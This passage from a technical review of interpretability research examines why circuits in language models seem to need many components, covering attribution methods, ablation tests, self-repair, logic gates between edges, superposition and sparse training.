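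A gap between neurons and learned features remained, and a better scoring method closed it. The method, RelP, changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. It holds the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and part of each MLP neuron's activation function at their values from the current run, and treats them as constants. What is left is linear, apart from products of two quantities inside the MLP. For a product h = p·q, multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives

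p · ∂h/∂p + q · ∂h/∂q = 2pq

This is twice the true value, so RelP halves the gradient at each product. The scores then add up to the same total at each layer. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. The researchers used the altered backward pass only for ranking and tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

With this ranking, about 200 MLP neurons gave almost complete recovery, and ablating them removed almost all of the behaviour. The abstract gives the number needed to control the model as on the order of 100. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position. The same neuron at two positions counts as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be below 200.

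Within this task, there is hardly any tail left to explain. But the count covers only MLP neurons, so it doesn't measure how many attention heads the task needs. The sentences also followed four fixed templates, and Arora and colleagues found a separate circuit for each template.

Counting connections gives a much larger number. The researchers ranked the connections between the 1,000 top-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 of them to recover more than 80%. But 200 neurons can have at most 19,900 connections to one another, so if 200 neurons are enough, that many connections should be enough too, not counting links to the input and output. The count is probably high because the connections were ranked poorly, much as greedy selection overstated the number of edges needed for indirect object identification.

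A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues took every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the model's five most likely next tokens. The Dallas question gave 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Scaling the strongest neuron in the capital-naming group was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. Arora and colleagues still list the number of neurons in a reasonably complete circuit as a limitation, because it is too many for a person to interpret easily.

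### Hundreds of features for ambiguous sentences

A different grammatical task produced a much longer tail. After "The guitarist knew the song", a sentence can end, or it can continue with "was too long". After "After the politician signed the bill", a comma means that the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for the features that decide between the two readings, using 24 sentences of each type. They measured recovery by the logit difference between the two continuations, and these are the circuits they labelled by hand:

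| Model | Sentence type | Features | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "knew the song" | 155 | 20% |
| Pythia-70M | "signed the bill" | 65 | 348% |
| Gemma-2-2B | "knew the song" | 179 | 7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | "signed the bill" | 182 | 23% |

As the researchers lowered the threshold and the circuits grew, F rose slowly toward 100%, sometimes dropping along the way. Getting close to 100% took many hundreds of features in Pythia. For Gemma, the researchers report over 1,000 in one place and thousands in another. They considered circuits of that size too large to label by hand.

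They attribute the 348% to missing features that favour the other reading, so part of the tail here consists of features that bring an inflated preference back down. Their averaging method may also contribute. They compute the recovered share for each sentence and then take the mean, so a few sentences with extreme shares can distort the result, as Wu and Barez found with single exam questions.

The count also leaves out some features that the task needs. Most features in the labelled circuits detect a single word, such as "the". Detectors for words that occurred in only one sentence often fell below the threshold, probably because Hanna and Mueller averaged each feature's effect over all the sentences. To compensate, they left Pythia's embeddings and first layer, and Gemma's first three layers, intact when measuring F.

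Changing the model's preference took far fewer features than reproducing it. In Pythia, the researchers raised the features that detect subjects, switched off those that detect objects, and adjusted a third group that marks the ends of clauses. This reversed the usual preference for the "signed the bill" sentences, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. A small set of features with recognisable grammatical roles can therefore change the preference, even though hundreds more affect its strength.

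### Ninety percent of what?

All these counts come from ablating parts of a model and measuring what remains. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) begins with an exact sum that requires no ablation. Oskin trained the study's main model from scratch on web text, using the architecture of GPT-2 small. Its 46,080 components are 36,864 MLP neurons and 9,216 attention channels. A channel is one of the 64 numbers that an attention head computes at each position before writing to the residual stream.

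Each of these components u holds a single number, a_u, and adds a_u times a fixed vector c_u to the stream. Its contribution to the logit of token t is

κ_u = a_u · (c_u · r_t), with Σ κ_u = N

where r_t is the direction in the final residual stream that raises the logit of t, adjusted for the last normalisation step. N is the net contribution of all the components. It excludes what the token and position embeddings add to the logit directly.

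To say how many components account for 90% of a prediction, one has to choose the total. Oskin compares three choices on 115 predictions, each of them the model's own first choice with a probability of at least 30%:

| Total | Median number of components for 90% | Share of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Net: positive minus negative contributions | 53 | 0.1% |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 | 26% |
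| All contributions, ignoring sign | 23,971 | 52% |

The same contributions can give very different counts, depending on how their signs are treated. Suppose three components contribute +5, +3 and +2, a hundred contribute +0.2 each, and a hundred contribute −0.2 each. The net is 10, which equals the sum of the three largest contributions. The positive contributions add up to 30, and reaching 90% of that takes 88 components. If signs are ignored, the total is 50, and reaching 90% takes 178.

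In Oskin's model, the negative contributions add up to about 20 times the net in the median prediction. Across the 18 models in the study, the median is seven times the net. Oskin argues that the usual counts are wrong because they treat these negative contributions as part of the answer. This objection applies to Elimadi's count of 343 features for 90% of the effects on indirect object identification, because that count comes from a sum that ignores signs.

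The net count has almost no tail. Across the five models in which Oskin varied the threshold, reaching 80% of the net took 0.75 to 0.82 times as many components as reaching 90%, and reaching 99% took 1.16 to 1.25 times as many. For a circuit with 53 components at 90%, that means 40 to 43 at 80% and 61 to 66 at 99%. The first 80 percentage points required about half a component each, and later points required between one and one and a half. By contrast, in Elimadi's edge curve, each point between 85% and 90% required hundreds of edges.

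However, a small net count with a short tail can result partly from arithmetic. If 100 components contribute +1 each and 90 contribute −1 each, the net is again 10, so nine positive components supply 90% of it and ten supply all of it. Nothing distinguishes those ten from the other 90 positive components. Whenever the positive contributions far exceed the net, adding components from most to least positive will reach 90% of the net early and 99% soon after, whether or not a small group of components does something special.

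The running total also goes past 100%. In Oskin's model, the positive contributions add up to about 21 times the net, so the total would climb to around 2,100% before the negative contributions brought it back to 100%. The six-edge example also overshot when ranked by signed effect, but by much less. The 53 components are unusually strong, since they make up 0.1% of the model but supply roughly 4% of all the positive contributions. But the sum alone can't show that the other 96% is irrelevant.

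The count also depends on other choices. Treating each head as one component lowers the median from 53 to 24. Five copies of the model, trained to nearly the same quality from different random seeds, gave medians from 45 to 107. Oskin also notes that the sum credits only the last component to handle the information and favours late layers. Gao and Gao's direct contributions had the same weakness. In *Explaining the Explainer*, a study of a transformer that generates mathematical formulas, van Breda and Acar (2026) conclude that direct contributions to the logits mainly reveal features that correlate with the output, and so are a poor way to find circuits.

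### Removing the leading components

Oskin therefore tested the ranking by setting components to zero at the position where the model makes its prediction. Zeroing the 128 largest contributors changed nearly every prediction, while zeroing 128 components chosen at random changed at most 5% of them, so the ranking evidently finds components that matter.

Oskin removed the largest contributor, then the two largest, and so on through the components that make up 90% of the net contribution, until the model's first choice changed. This took a median of 13 removals. These components are necessary as a group, though not necessarily individually. The median excludes the 27% of predictions for which no number of removals from the list changed the answer. In a test that removed fixed numbers of components and included every prediction, it took 32 removals to change the median prediction. The step-by-step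 procedure also stops at the first change, although in the models that Oskin trained, removing more components sometimes restored the original answer.

When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the logit of the predicted token fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair.

### Eight components that keep the answer

To test whether a small set of components at one position was sufficient, Oskin zeroed all the other components there and recomputed the values of those in the set. The set counted as sufficient if the model's top prediction stayed the same.

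The search for such a set begins with the components whose removal changed the prediction. If keeping them alone does not produce the token, the search finds the component whose contribution has fallen furthest below its normal level and adds the components that normally drive it. It repeats this until the token is the top prediction, then discards any components that aren't needed to keep it there.

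The median set had eight components, or 0.017% of the model. Eight random components didn't give the right token on any of 115 predictions, and the eight largest contributors did so on only 7%. For a text ending "When everything is going well then you just", where the model predicts "have", the search found a set of 18 components, seven of them attention channels, at five depths. Across twelve models trained elsewhere, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the sufficient set ranged from two to 16 components.

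These numbers are striking, but the test is lenient in the same way as accuracy was in the CodeLlama experiment. A circuit would pass even if it kept only a tenth of the model's margin between the most likely token and the second most likely.

The test also applies to a single position. The rest of the network runs normally on all earlier words, and the attention channels in the set can read the results. For indirect object identification, the count would omit the duplicate token and induction heads because they act before the last position. Gao and Gao's sufficiency test had the same limitation.

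For 12% of the 150 predictions that Oskin sampled, no components were needed, because the token embedding alone gave the same answer with everything else at that position zeroed. Oskin excluded these, along with about 17 on which the search built sets of 489 components on average without producing the token. The median of eight therefore describes the predictions for which a small set was easiest to find.

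The search also requires knowing the target token, since every step checks whether that token ranks first. It can show that a small set exists but can't predict the token in advance. As with Wu and Barez's search, some sets may work by accident. Oskin's evidence against this is that random sets fail and that a set depends on its context. When Oskin kept the same components in a different text, where the intact model predicts another token, they produced the original token only 7% of the time.

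Many predictions also have several sufficient sets. Oskin repeated the search from random starting points and found sets of about the same size. On average, the sets from the two searches shared about a third of the components that appeared in either, and in a fifth of cases they shared none. The eight components are therefore one of several sets that preserve the answer, which makes it hard to call them the algorithm behind it. Each set also applies to only one prediction, while an algorithm for a task has to work on many inputs. The sets for different sentences might add up to a much longer list.

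### Is the rest only traffic?

Oskin attributes the tens of thousands of other contributions mostly to the overhead of running a transformer, which has to move information between layers and fit many features into one residual stream. On this view, nothing about this overhead favours the predicted token, so its contributions to that token's logit nearly cancel.

The leading contributors usually can't produce the model's answer alone. When Oskin kept only the components that make up 90% of the net, a median of 57 in this test, the predicted token's lead over its nearest rival fell by 10.8 logits. To stay in first place, the token would have needed odds of about 50,000 to 1 against the runner-up in the intact model, and few predictions are that certain. Keeping a random set of the same size reduced the lead much more, by 36.2 logits.

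One reason is that the leading contributors depend on other components for their inputs. Oskin traced them back to the components that drive them, then to the components that drive those, until the list stopped growing. It reached a median of 736 components, or 1.6% of the model. The list is still incomplete, because the tracing stops at attention channels and doesn't follow them to earlier words. A prediction therefore depends on at least ten times as many components as the count of 53 suggests, though still far fewer than 11,974.

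Oskin tested whether the components outside the circuit prepare for later tokens. Keeping only the circuit at one position harmed predictions of the next 512 tokens about as much as keeping an equal number of random components, so Oskin concludes that the components outside the circuit are not mainly storing information for later. But both conditions remove more than 99.8% of the components at that position, so they would do about equal harm even if the removed components did store such information. The size of the harm is better evidence. Loss on the next 16 tokens rose by 0.09 when Oskin kept the circuit and by 0.07 with random components, so what the model computes at one position does have some later use.

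Another possible explanation for the tail is that its components contribute to rival answers. Across six models, the second-ranked token received 63% to 84% as much net contribution as the top token, while a random token received none. However, Oskin found that in the smaller models a rival's circuit has a few dozen components, which is too few to explain the tail. The high percentages for the second-ranked token also mean that much of the top token's net contribution goes to any plausible next word and doesn't help to choose between them. A count based on the logit difference, which most circuit studies use, would therefore have a smaller net contribution and might select different components.

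The most direct evidence for the traffic explanation comes from fitting each layer with one fixed linear map that predicts the residual stream after the layer from the stream before it. Oskin reports that these maps account for 74% of what a typical layer adds. That figure is the square root of a ratio of squared lengths. The ratio itself, which is the usual measure of a statistical fit, is about 55%, so about 45% is unexplained.

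A fixed map may also carry content, because its output depends on the incoming vector, which may already contain part of the answer. When Oskin replaced the components at the position with these maps, the model still gave the right token on a quarter of predictions, so some of what Oskin calls traffic must help produce the answer. The maps still support the sufficiency result, because they show that small sufficient sets are not just a product of blanking out the rest of the model. With the map's output in place of the missing components, the same type of search needed 18 components, compared with 16 when the background was zero.

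Another of Oskin's experiments suggests a simpler source of cancelling contributions. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, so neurons that look inactive still add a little to every logit. In a version of the model with ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for negative inputs, the count without signs fell from 23,971 to 3,133, while the net count fell only from 53 to 32. Many of the contributions in the tail may therefore come from neurons that look inactive and have nothing to do with the token. The comparison is imperfect because the ReLU model predicts text less well.

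Some negative contributions do have a function, as the brake heads in Gao and Gao's study show. Oskin looked for components dedicated to suppressing the second-ranked token and found none, but that search would miss components that correct a general bias.

Oskin's objection to sums that ignore sign is sound, and it removes one common reason for thinking that a single prediction involves half the network. It does not remove the tail of a recovery curve, because the denominator of F is the net difference between the intact and ablated scores, which cancelling contributions do not inflate.

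### Which counts conflict

Only two results directly conflict. In one study of subject–verb agreement, it took about 50,000 neurons to recover half of the behaviour, while in another, about 200 were enough to recover nearly all of it. The counts differ because the researchers defined and ranked neurons differently, and the smaller count is the better guide to how many neurons the task needs.

The two studies of learned features are compatible. Both used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, but Marks and colleagues report the circuit size that recovers most of the behaviour, where the curve is still steep, while Hanna and Mueller report the size that recovers close to 100%. The tasks also differ, since a verb form depends on one property of the subject, while the reading of an ambiguous sentence depends on the particular verb and nouns.

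The gap between the more than 1,000 features that ambiguous sentences need in Gemma and the roughly 200 neurons that agreement needs in the larger Llama is harder to explain. The Llama count covers only MLP neurons and uses a better ranking. The Gemma count also includes features of attention outputs and the residual stream, where the same information can appear again after each layer. Applying the newer ranking to the ambiguous sentences would show how much of the gap is due to the difference in task.

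The count can depend heavily on the criterion, even within one study. van Breda and Acar found circuits of 47 to 84 heads and MLP layers for producing a logarithm, depending on the ablation and on whether the search had to preserve accuracy or the logit. Oskin's counts all describe the same model but vary much more, because they measure credit, necessity, sufficiency and dependence.

| Study and model | Unit | Criterion | Count |
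|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B | Learned features and error terms | Most of verb agreement recovered | About 100 and 500 |
| Marks and colleagues, same models | Coordinates of outputs and of the residual stream | Half of verb agreement recovered | About 1,500 and 50,000 |
| Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | MLP neurons, counted per position | Nearly all of verb agreement recovered | About 200 |
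| Hanna and Mueller, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B | Learned features | Preference between two readings nearly recovered | Many hundreds and over 1,000 |
| van Breda and Acar, formula-writing transformer | Heads and MLP layers | Logarithm produced, under several tests | 47 to 84 |
| Oskin, GPT-2 small architecture | MLP neurons and attention channels | 90% of net contributions to one logit | 53 |
| Oskin, same model | Same | 90% of positive contributions | 11,974 |
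| Oskin, same model | Same | 90% of contributions without signs | 23,971 |
| Oskin, same model | Same | Removal changes the top token, where any removal from the list does | 13 |
| Oskin, same model | Same | Kept alone at one position, top token unchanged | 8 |
| Oskin, same model | Same | Leading contributors plus everything traced as driving them | 736 |

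## Why contributions spread over so many components

Better rankings and better-chosen units shorten the lists of parts, but some of the spread remains. Gao and Gao's reader heads, for example, had little effect individually but a large effect together, even on new prompts. A limit on each head's output only partly explains this, because boosting three readers did not fully make up for the other seventeen. Cancelling contributions don't explain it, because they inflate sums of credit but not the recovered share F.

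A long tail of weak components could have at least six other causes. A component is part of the computation if the intact network uses it to reach its answer. It is a measurement artifact if it is in the tail only because of how researchers ranked the components, replaced the removed ones, chose the units of analysis or mixed the prompts.

### Backups and self-repair

When researchers ablate a component, later components receive different inputs and may make up for part of the loss. The measured effect is then smaller than the component's contribution:

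drop in the logit = direct contribution − self-repair

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit of the right answer, and later components add 0.7 more than usual when the head is ablated. The logit drops by only 0.3, so a ranking based on ablation would place this head below a head that adds 0.4 and has no backup.

The backup name movers in the circuit for indirect object identification behave this way. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation between whole attention layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors backups.

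Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text instead of a narrow task. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It did not fully restore the heads' direct contributions, and it varied widely between prompts, sometimes overcorrecting.

Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms that partly compensate for a removed head, neither of which requires a spare copy of it. One is the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size. If removing a head's output makes the vector smaller, the divisor shrinks and every other contribution becomes slightly larger. Suppose the head adds 0.5, everything else adds 3.0, and the ablation shrinks the divisor by 5%. Everything else then adds 3.0 / 0.95 = 3.16, and the logit drops by 0.34 instead of 0.5. They found that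 this step can repair up to 30% of a head's direct contribution. The other mechanism is a small set of MLP neurons that normally oppose the head's output and do so less when it is missing.

Self-repair puts components in the wrong order on a recovery curve. Components are usually ranked in the intact network, where backups can compensate for a missing component, but a small circuit leaves out most of those backups. A head that seemed unimportant in the intact network may therefore be essential in the circuit, and the curve stays low until that head is added.

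Redundancy without ranking errors should shorten a curve, because if either of two heads can do a job, a circuit needs only one of them. The curve gets longer when the ranking includes both heads, which adds edges for no gain, or when it places both too low.

One can tell a backed-up component from a weak one by ablating it twice, once normally and once with all later components and the final normalisation frozen at their intact values. Ablating a weak component has little effect in either run, while ablating a backed-up one has a small effect in the normal run and a large effect in the frozen run.

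The extra output that later components produce after an ablation is an artifact of the measurement, because the intact network has no missing output to compensate for. But duplicate components that all write to the output in normal operation are part of the computation, even if the network could work without any one of them.

### Edges that score zero on their own

Two edges can matter a great deal together even when neither matters alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways edges combine at the component that receives them. An AND gate responds only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate responds if any one of them is, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

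The researchers built each gate in a toy transformer, where two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, feed a component B. Each head outputs 1, except A₂ in the ADDER gate, which outputs 1.5. Ablating a head sets its output to 0. For inputs that sum to x, B outputs max(0, x − 1) for AND, min(x, 1) for OR and x for ADDER.

| Gate | Intact output | Drop without A₁ | Drop without A₂ | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
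| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the OR gate, each edge scores zero, although the two together account for the entire output. EAP also gives both edges a score of zero, because B's output is flat around x = 2. EAP-IG with five points gives each edge 0.4, which is close to half the true total.

ACDC keeps exactly one of the two OR edges. Removing the first has no effect, but the other is then essential, so the order of the search determines which one remains. Edge Pruning also keeps one, and which one depends on the starting values of its masks.

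Suppose an OR gate supplies the last 10% of a behaviour in GPT-2 small and EAP ranks the edges. The gate's two edges tie for last place with all the edges that do nothing. Recovery may stay at 90% for thousands of edges until one of the two is added, even though the last 10% needs only one edge. With an AND gate, each edge gets credit for the whole output, so the scores add up to twice the true effect, and recovery does not rise until both edges are included.

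Restoring edges to a fully ablated network finds the OR edges that removal misses, because either one alone brings back the whole output. It misses AND edges, because neither one alone has any effect. Chen and colleagues therefore search in both directions and label edges AND if only the removal search finds them, OR if only the restoration search does, and ADDER if both do.

Chen and colleagues tested these labels on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. They also compared the gates with the roles in the hand-found circuit. The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition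 head. AND gates usually combined different roles. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate token head and a previous token head.

The sorting assumes that the two searches should return equally many edges. If one list is too long, ADDER edges get the wrong label. Real components also respond by degrees, so few edges will fit one of the three types exactly.

In these experiments, ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates, so OR gates better explain the last few percent of a behaviour than the bulk of it. OR gates also seem to lengthen some curves more than others. Combining the two searches clearly increased how much of the behaviour EAP's circuits recovered, but made little difference for ACDC and Edge Pruning, which already keep one edge of each OR gate.

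Self-repair and OR gates both make the effect of removing two components together larger than the sum of their separate effects. To tell them apart, one can remove one component and check whether the other's output changes. It changes in self-repair, but in an OR gate it stays the same and is already enough for the downstream component.

An AND gate fails if any one of its edges is missing, so all of them belong to the computation. An OR gate needs only one of its edges, so its late appearance on a recovery curve results from how the edges are ranked.

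### Functions that do not match the units

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them. The network kept only the two most important features when features were often active, but kept all five when each was rarely active, with their directions spaced 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon.

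This arrangement causes interference. In the pentagon, a feature with strength 1 also produces a false reading of cos 72° = 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the other two features. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove these readings, as long as few features are active at once.

Superposition can produce a long tail because researchers often ablate units that do not line up with the features. Suppose one feature points in a random direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream, and a later component reads the stream along that direction. A single number then describes the whole signal between them. But if researchers keep individual coordinates of the stream, starting with those that carry the most signal, they need about 95 of the 768 to recover half of it, 340 for 90% and 565 for 99%. Even one feature can therefore show diminishing returns, with each percentage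 point requiring about 2 coordinates up to 50%, 6 from there to 90%, and 25 from 90% to 99%.

Interference adds weak effects from features unrelated to the task. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√768, or 3.6%. Elimadi's autoencoder had an average of 32 active features. If 32 features are active and equally strong, the other 31 typically disturb the reading of one feature by √31 × 3.6%, or about 20% of its strength. Every component that writes one of those 31 features then has a small effect on the answer.

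For subject–verb agreement, circuits of learned features needed far fewer parts than circuits of output coordinates, which fits this account. But Arora and colleagues also recovered nearly all of that behaviour with a circuit of about 200 hidden neurons. Superposition therefore can't be adding much to the count for that task, given a good choice of neurons and a good ranking.

Elimadi's adversarially trained model is weaker evidence. It had fewer active features and a shorter tail than the standard model, as one would expect if it had less interference, but more accurate gradient estimates could have produced the same result.

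To test for a mismatch between functions and units, one can change only the units. If the same prompts, ablation and search give a much shorter tail for learned features than for neurons, the long tail came from using neurons as the units. One test for interference is to change words that are irrelevant to the task. Interference depends on which other features are active, so these changes should alter the size of the small effects and often their sign. Averaging the effects over 200 unrelated prompts should shrink them by a factor of about 14. There is no reason to expect either result if the small effects come from backups or logic gates.

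The extra units in the residual-stream example are an artifact of measurement, because they are fragments of one feature. Interference, however, affects the output, so a circuit that reproduces every logit exactly has to include it. But it is a side effect of storing many features in a small space and doesn't help compute the answer.

### Different prompts, different circuits

Researchers usually find one circuit for a whole set of prompts, so a long tail may come from combining several smaller circuits. Suppose a task has ten sentence templates, and each needs 100 edges, of which 40 are shared by every template and 60 are unique to that one. A circuit for all ten needs 40 + 10 × 60 = 640 edges. Averaging over templates also lowers the scores of the specialised edges. An edge that adds 0.5 for one template and nothing for the others averages 0.05, so it ranks below a shared edge that adds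 0.1 for every template.

Rai and colleagues looked for such differences within four standard tasks. They wrote 32 variants, for example by changing the number of names in a sentence or replacing the names with labels such as "Person X". They compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants across three models. A circuit passed if it recovered about as much of the other variant's behaviour as that variant's own circuit did, allowing for noise. In 43 pairs both circuits passed, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did.

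The seven pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, but even there, the two circuits in a pair typically had a Jaccard similarity of 0.45, meaning that 45% of the edges found in at least one circuit were found in both. If the circuits are the same size, their union has about 1.4 times as many edges as one circuit. That increase is modest, although it might be larger for a mixture of many variants. The overlap may also be inflated, because every circuit had to contain 5% of the model's edges whether or not the variant needed that many.

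When Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, the pooled circuit was clearly a combination, with 98% of its edges also appearing in at least one of the two separate circuits. They then tried to find the groups automatically by clustering the attribution scores of single examples. The clusters separated the tasks cleanly and kept the variants in the seven pairs mostly apart. For the other pairs of variants, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

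A direct comparison of circuit sizes requires a separate circuit for every prompt. Wu and Barez made that comparison for indirect object identification, and also compared two ways of finding circuits for single exam questions. The approximate results are:

| Model and task | How the circuit was found | Edges | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object identification | EAP-IG, pooled over the dataset | 1,000 | 65% |
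| GPT-2 small, indirect object identification | EAP-IG, one circuit per sentence | 1,000 | Under 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU questions | EAP-IG, one circuit per question | 200,000 | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU questions | Best of ten candidates per question | 5,000 | 60% |

The first two rows are evidence against pooling as the cause of the tail in indirect object identification. If each sentence used its own small circuit, the circuits for single sentences should have done better at the same size, but they did worse. According to Wu and Barez, this is because averaging over many sentences makes up for some of the flaws in single-prompt scores. The last two rows show a fortyfold reduction, but both concern circuits for single questions, so the gain comes from a better search, not from separating the prompts.

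Another of their results suggests that the sentences share a mechanism. For one sentence, scores computed on that sentence gave a poor circuit, while scores computed on other sentences in the dataset gave small circuits that worked. They separately compared seven 500-edge circuits for one sentence: the pooled circuit, the sentence's own circuit and five from other sentences. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven. Combining circuits like these would give a long list of edges, but many would be alternatives to one another.

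*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this distinction more thoroughly, using a copying task. The prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model has to supply the target word next. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control set that followed natural word frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

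Differences between the circuits had little to do with word frequency. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.37 for circuits from different bands. Only 21% to 27% of the edges from a given band appeared in all three of its circuits. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average almost exactly as accurate on another run's test data as on their own.

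In the largest model, the edges common to the circuits for all five word sets gave about 12% accuracy on their own. Adding the edges that the study classes as specific to one set raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 points on the others, so these edges helped with every kind of word. In all but the smallest model, however, edges found for at least three of the five sets were enough to recover 99% or more of what the common edges lacked. The two results are compatible if the edges can replace one another, or if the first test also included edges that some of the other sets shared.

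The same methods can detect real specialisation. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those models the circuits differed in both edges and performance.

A long combined list of components is not enough to show that different prompts need different circuits. Testing this requires finding a circuit for each group of prompts, using the same method and the same target for F, and running it on the other groups. If pooling caused the tail, the group circuits should be smaller than the pooled one and fail on one another's prompts. If they differ but work on one another's prompts, redundancy or noise in the search is more likely. Random groups of the same size would provide a control.

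When the groups of prompts need different circuits, every edge in the pooled list is part of the computation for some prompt. The length of the list still comes from pooling prompts in the measurement, since no single answer uses every edge.

### Networks in states that never occur normally

Ablation can disturb a network so much that the circuit needs extra components just to make the network work normally again. Suppose a late component works only when its input includes a constant of about 5, and fifty earlier components supply 0.1 each. Although none of the fifty carries information about the prompt, the circuit needs nearly all of them under zero ablation. Under mean ablation it needs none, because the replacement values supply the constant.

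In the copying circuits, the measured contribution of edges depended heavily on the replacement values. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the supposedly specialised edges added 76 percentage points of accuracy on their own word set under resample ablation, 14 points under mean ablation and 0.4 under zero ablation. Under zero ablation, circuits in the three largest models gave almost no correct answers.

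This comparison favours resample ablation, because ACDC used it to select the circuits. A search under zero ablation might have found larger circuits that supplied the missing constants themselves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore shows that the circuits rely on values from the ablated parts, but not how many extra edges it would take to replace those values.

Other evidence supports this. Gao and Gao's 67 heads preserved none of the behaviour when the other heads' outputs were replaced with averages from ordinary text. In Li and Janson's experiments, optimal ablation reduced the damage from removing components.

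One can test whether a tail only restores normal conditions by taking a circuit that includes the tail and replacing only the outputs of the tail's components, with zero in one run and with their averages over the task's prompts in another. If F falls in the first run but holds in the second, the network depends on the tail's average output but not on any information that varies between prompts. If F falls in both runs, the tail carries information about the answer. If the tail's components were redundant, F would stay the same in both runs.

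A tail that passes this test comes mostly from how contributions are measured. The network needs the constants, but they don't determine which answer it gives. Whether such parts belong in the circuit depends on what the researchers are trying to explain, as with the edge that supplied positions in Miller and colleagues' toy transformer.

### Rare cases and memorised facts

Some behaviours have no general rule that covers every case. A model that completes "The capital of France is" must have stored the answer, and that answer doesn't help with the capital of Mongolia. If each fact needs its own parts, a circuit for the whole task needs at least as many parts as there are facts.

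Suppose there are 1,000 facts, each with its own neuron, and the fact at rank r comes up with frequency proportional to 1/r. The 24 most common facts account for half of all questions. Reaching 90% takes about 470 neurons, and 99% takes about 930. This is the logarithmic curve that fitted part of Elimadi's data. Every neuron in the tail is needed to recall its fact, and its average effect is small only because that fact is rare. For example, a neuron that adds 2 logits on one prompt in 200 has an average effect of 0.01 logits.

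Olah (2024) described a version of this problem in a note on the possible "dark matter" of neural networks. Sparse autoencoders tend to find features that occur fairly often. A network may contain many others that researchers can't see because they are too rare for the autoencoders to learn. In a circuit of learned features, these rare features would be part of the reconstruction error, and each would explain only a little of it.

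Hanna and Mueller's study of ambiguous sentences provides some direct evidence that averaging hides specialised parts. Detectors for words that occurred in only one sentence often fell below the threshold for inclusion in the circuit.

The copying experiments partly test whether rare words need extra parts. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, circuits for the least common words contained 4.9% of the edges (about 3,900), compared with 4.1% (about 3,300) for the most common. But the edges beyond the common core also worked on other words, so they don't seem specific to rare ones. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. These results provide little evidence about memorised facts, because copying a random word requires no stored knowledge about it. The study also did not examine features inside components, where detectors for particular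 words are most likely to be.

If rare cases cause the long tail, each component in it should have a large effect on a few prompts and almost none on the rest, whereas a generally weak component has a small effect on many. The combined circuit should also keep growing as researchers add prompts about new facts. If the prompts instead mix a few templates, the circuit should stop growing once every template is included.

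A tail that comes from knowledge of rare cases is fully part of the computation, since removing it would remove that knowledge. Rare cases are a plausible cause of the tail for exam questions, each of which may draw on different facts, but a poor explanation for the tail in indirect object identification, where the sentences follow a few templates and the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

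## What happens when a network is trained to be sparse

Training the network differently can also show where a long tail comes from. If a network with very few connections can learn the same behaviour, the task does not require thousands of small contributions, and the tail must come from ordinary training or from the measurement. Elimadi's adversarially trained GPT-2 had a shorter tail than its standard counterpart, but its training did not directly reward small circuits. Other researchers have trained networks to be sparse by limiting the number of nonzero weights, active neurons, or positions an attention head can read from.

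### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. (This is a different group from Gao and Gao, who studied the labelling task.) A weight is a number that multiplies a signal passing from one unit to another. In an ordinary (dense) network, almost no weight is exactly zero, so every neuron reads from and writes to every channel (coordinate) of the residual stream. In the sparsest OpenAI models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and a neuron connects to only a few channels.

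Training starts with a dense network. After each update, the procedure keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number it keeps falls steadily, usually over the first half of training, until it reaches the target. A weight set to zero still receives updates, and it returns if an update makes it large enough to rank among those kept.

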